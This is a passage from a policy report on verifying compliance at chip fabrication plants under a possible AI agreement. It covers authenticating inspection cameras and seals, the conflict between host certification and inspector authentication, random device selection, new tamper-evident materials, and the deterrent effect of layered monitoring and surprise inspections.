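Another remedy is to change the scene in ways the host cannot predict. Baldwin and colleagues built a test rig that projected spots of coloured light onto a toolbox. An adapted IAEA camera viewed the toolbox through a set of mirrors about two metres away. Inspectors would control the colour and timing of the spots, then look for the same sequence in the pictures. A photograph or an old recording would not show the right sequence. In the test rig, the light reached the scene and a spot was visible even in a bright room. The software to detect the spots automatically and the link to the camera's timing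 still had to be developed.

In a lithography bay, inspectors would probably have to use only the rig's red and near-infrared sources, because its blue light could expose the photoresist.

The third approach places a special clock in the camera's view. In *Analog Video Authentication and Seal Verification Equipment Development*, Weeks, Phillips and colleagues describe a November 2011 trial of such a clock during an international exercise in monitoring the dismantlement of nuclear weapons. The cameras were analogue and could not sign their pictures. The clock displayed the time as a pattern of lights, together with a code calculated from the time and a secret key. A replayed recording would show an old time, and anyone who faked a new time could not calculate the matching code without the key.

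The clock worked in principle but was hard to use. To stop the host from filming the lights with another camera, the developers narrowed the beam so that all the lights were visible only within an 18-inch circle at a distance of 15 feet. But moving the clock slightly shifted the beam a long way across the room. Because of the room, they also had to put the clock so far from the camera that the software had trouble telling which lights were on.

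Even a perfect clock would authenticate only the part of the scene that contained it, since someone could place a dummy machine beside a genuine clock. In a fab, inspectors could also visit without notice and compare the live picture with the bay. They could hold a numbered card next to the scanner and check that it appeared in the picture.

### Who examines the device last?

The host has to certify a device before accepting it, and the inspectorate has to authenticate the device before relying on it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, explain that either job alone is relatively straightforward. The two jobs conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. If the inspectorate has it last, the host may fear a hidden microphone or transmitter. If the host has it last, the inspectorate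 may fear a hidden switch that makes the device ignore a violation.

The host and the inspectorate can each veto the device's design, but they need different levels of confidence. MacArthur and colleagues write that the host requires total confidence that no secrets will escape, while the inspectorate requires "appropriate" confidence in the results.

New START, a treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear forces, gave the host considerable control over inspectors' equipment. The inspecting country had to send its equipment, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present. Between inspections, the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024).

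That paper calls authentication an open problem in arms control and proposes differential fuzz testing as a way to look for tampering. Testers give two systems the same large set of varied inputs and look for differences in their responses. An inspectorate might compare a camera from the fab with a trusted copy in its own laboratory. The test could miss a hidden function that responds only to one rare signal.

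The 2011 exercise showed that certification can interfere with authentication. Once the host had certified the clock, nobody could connect a computer to it without cancelling the certification. Staff therefore had to type the clock's 128-bit key into a database by hand, which risked errors and exposed the key to more people.

MacArthur and colleagues recommend that neither side supply sealed "black boxes" or secret keys, because the other side cannot check them. Yet the IAEA's camera relies on a private key inside a sealed core. The parties might resolve this by agreeing on the core's design, letting the host examine the core before it holds a key, and then having each camera generate its own. The host might still worry that the camera's signatures, which look like random digits, could conceal other information. A signature method that allows only one valid signature for each picture would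 remove most of that risk.

### Sharing control of the devices

The parties could share a device that one of them supplies, build one together, publish the design, or choose units at random for examination. They can also combine these arrangements.

Joint use, which the IAEA's cameras already allow, has the most operational experience behind it. Public-key signatures let each party check the pictures without being able to forge them, so a fab's owner could confirm that the inspectorate had not invented an incriminating picture. But joint use does not reassure an owner who suspects the device itself, since someone else still supplies the sealed core.

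With a jointly built device, both sides work on the design and keep identical copies of it, so each knows what the device can and cannot do. MacArthur and colleagues think this can be very effective but describe it as only partially tested. The host would also learn about every weakness the designers failed to fix. The work could be slow. In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) wrote that research on these problems had already been going on for 30 years.

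An open design lets outside experts look for flaws, and neither side has to trust the other's engineers. But inspectors must still confirm that a particular unit follows the design, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems for AI chips. They want highly vetted, open-source designs for security features, and a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with its published design. The same method could help with the chips inside seals and cameras, but the countries best able to scan chips this way may also be the best at producing a convincing substitute chip.

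Random selection most directly addresses the question of who has the device last. MacArthur and colleagues propose that the host certify several identical copies. The inspectorate would then pick one to use and at least one to take home, and any others would go into storage under joint seal. Inspectors can dismantle the copy they take home without affecting the host's certification of the one in use. Weeks and colleagues add that if inspectors found tampering in the copy, they would also treat the installed unit as compromised and reject its data.

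Suppose the host certifies ten cameras, and inspectors choose one to install and three to examine. The table assumes that an examination always reveals an alteration.

| Cameras the host alters | Chance that inspectors find one | Chance that inspectors install an altered camera and find nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |

The host's chance of success could never exceed about 13 percent. But a fab would need many cameras, and the odds are worse for the inspectorate if it installs most of the units. If it installed 20 out of 25 and examined the other five, a host that altered one camera would have an 80 percent chance of getting it installed. If inspectors also chose the positions at random, the chance of getting it installed at one particular scanner would be only 4 percent, but this would not help the inspectorate if the host could cheat with any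 scanner.

MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, largely because someone has to keep every copy secure until the selection is made. It also protects only against tampering that happened before the selection. Seals and cameras in a fab would stay there for years, so inspectors would need to keep replacing some at random and examining the ones they remove.

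### Materials that bruise and other newer devices

Researchers at Sandia have developed a seal and an enclosure that turn brown where someone has damaged them. The material contains small beads soaked in L-DOPA, a chemical that reacts irreversibly with oxygen to make melanin, the pigment that colours skin and hair. Damage lets in air, and the stain can begin to appear within an hour and is very easy to see within a day. The beads come in several colours, and their random arrangement identifies each seal (Nuclear Engineering International).

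An inspector could check such a seal without a camera or special reader, which would help in a fab that banned outside electronics. The stain might also show where someone had tried to get into an enclosure. The devices were still prototypes when the magazine interviewed the researchers, who emphasised that the IAEA was not a customer. A fab would have to test them for vapours and particles, and inspectors might find the colours harder to judge under a lithography bay's yellow lights.

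Sandia and Savannah River National Laboratory have also built a ceramic seal with a brittle body, a fluorescent coating and electronics that detect opening or penetration. Haddal and colleagues thought it could eventually replace the metal cap seal. It might not suit a cleanroom, though. A broken ceramic body would shed fragments, and inspectors need ultraviolet light to see the coating, so they would have to take the seal out of the lithography area or shield it while they checked it.

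Other researchers are trying to protect whole computers. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) builds on earlier work that used radio waves to detect tampering. Opening an enclosure or moving something inside it changes how radio waves travel through it, and a reconfigurable surface can vary the reflections. This approach would be worth testing on the cabinet that holds a camera's recorder. It would be much harder to use on a working scanner, because the scanner's stages move constantly and its owner may not allow radio transmissions nearby.

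Scher and Thiergart describe a harsher option for AI chips, an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone breaks in. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to five years to develop. No host would accept this for a scanner that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a seal could reasonably destroy its own keys, as the IAEA's electronic seal already does.

None of this work has produced a finished device for a fab. Baker and colleagues expect that adversaries could get around the monitoring devices for AI chips until researchers make substantial progress. They call for pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system as an adversary would. An inspectorate for fabs would need red teams that included people with a chipmaker's skills and instruments.

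### Would layers and surprise visits deter a chipmaker?

The usual reply to these doubts is that a seal or camera does not have to be unbeatable, because a cheating host would have to defeat several devices at once, without mistakes, while inspectors might arrive at any time. Proposals for AI agreements generally assume this mix of devices and inspections. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which let inspectors examine a suspect site.

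The history of arms control gives this reply some support. Baker looked at the strongest widely used verification system in each of three main categories of nuclear treaty and found no known major failures. States had made at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the systems had detected all of them. But undiscovered violations would not appear in this record. The record also covers whole verification systems, so it does not show how well the seals or cameras would have performed on their own.

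Layers of monitoring help most when they have different weaknesses. If a host had a 10 percent chance of secretly defeating a seal and the same chance with a camera, it would have a 1 percent chance of defeating both, provided the two attempts were independent. If both devices used the same chip and the host had found a flaw in it, the chance of defeating both could be close to 10 percent. An advanced chipmaker is more likely to find such a flaw because its laboratories routinely open finished chips and examine their circuits to find out why they failed. The same skills could help it study or copy the electronics in a monitoring device. The inspectorate should therefore follow the IAEA's practice of pairing devices that work differently, for example by adding a passive seal to an electronic one.

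Random replacement would also make cheating riskier. Suppose inspectors replaced a quarter of the devices each year and examined the old ones in their own laboratory. A host that had altered one device would face a 25 percent chance of discovery in the first year. If it had to alter both a seal and a camera, the chance would rise to 44 percent, and to 82 percent over three years. Even if the laboratory recognised only half the altered devices, the three-year chance would be about 55 percent. In the earlier example of 1,500 seals, inspectors would replace 375 a year. At an assumed $3,000 for each electronic seal, the new ones would cost about $1.1 million a year, which is small compared with the price of a scanner.

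These odds would deter a host only if getting caught had consequences. Johnston and Maerli point out that international safeguards had no automatic penalties, and that a state might escape sanctions by bargaining, delaying or promising to behave better. A host might also deny altering the device and accuse the inspectorate's laboratory of planting the evidence. The parties could reduce that risk by examining each removed device together, or by letting a third party keep an untouched sample.

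Surprise visits work best against long violations. If inspectors arrived at random times, on average once every 30 days, a host that secretly ran a supposedly idle scanner for 90 days would have about a 5 percent chance of avoiding a visit, compared with 79 percent if it ran the scanner for one week. The inspectors would also need to reach the scanner quickly, because an hour spent at the gate and in the changing room might give the host time to stop the machine and remove the wafers.

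The inspectorate would find its devices hardest to trust when using them to show that nobody had modified a machine. A chipmaker's laboratories would help it make an unauthorised part look like an approved one, or restore a seal that someone had opened. They would do far less to help it hide a missing scanner from an inspector standing in the bay.
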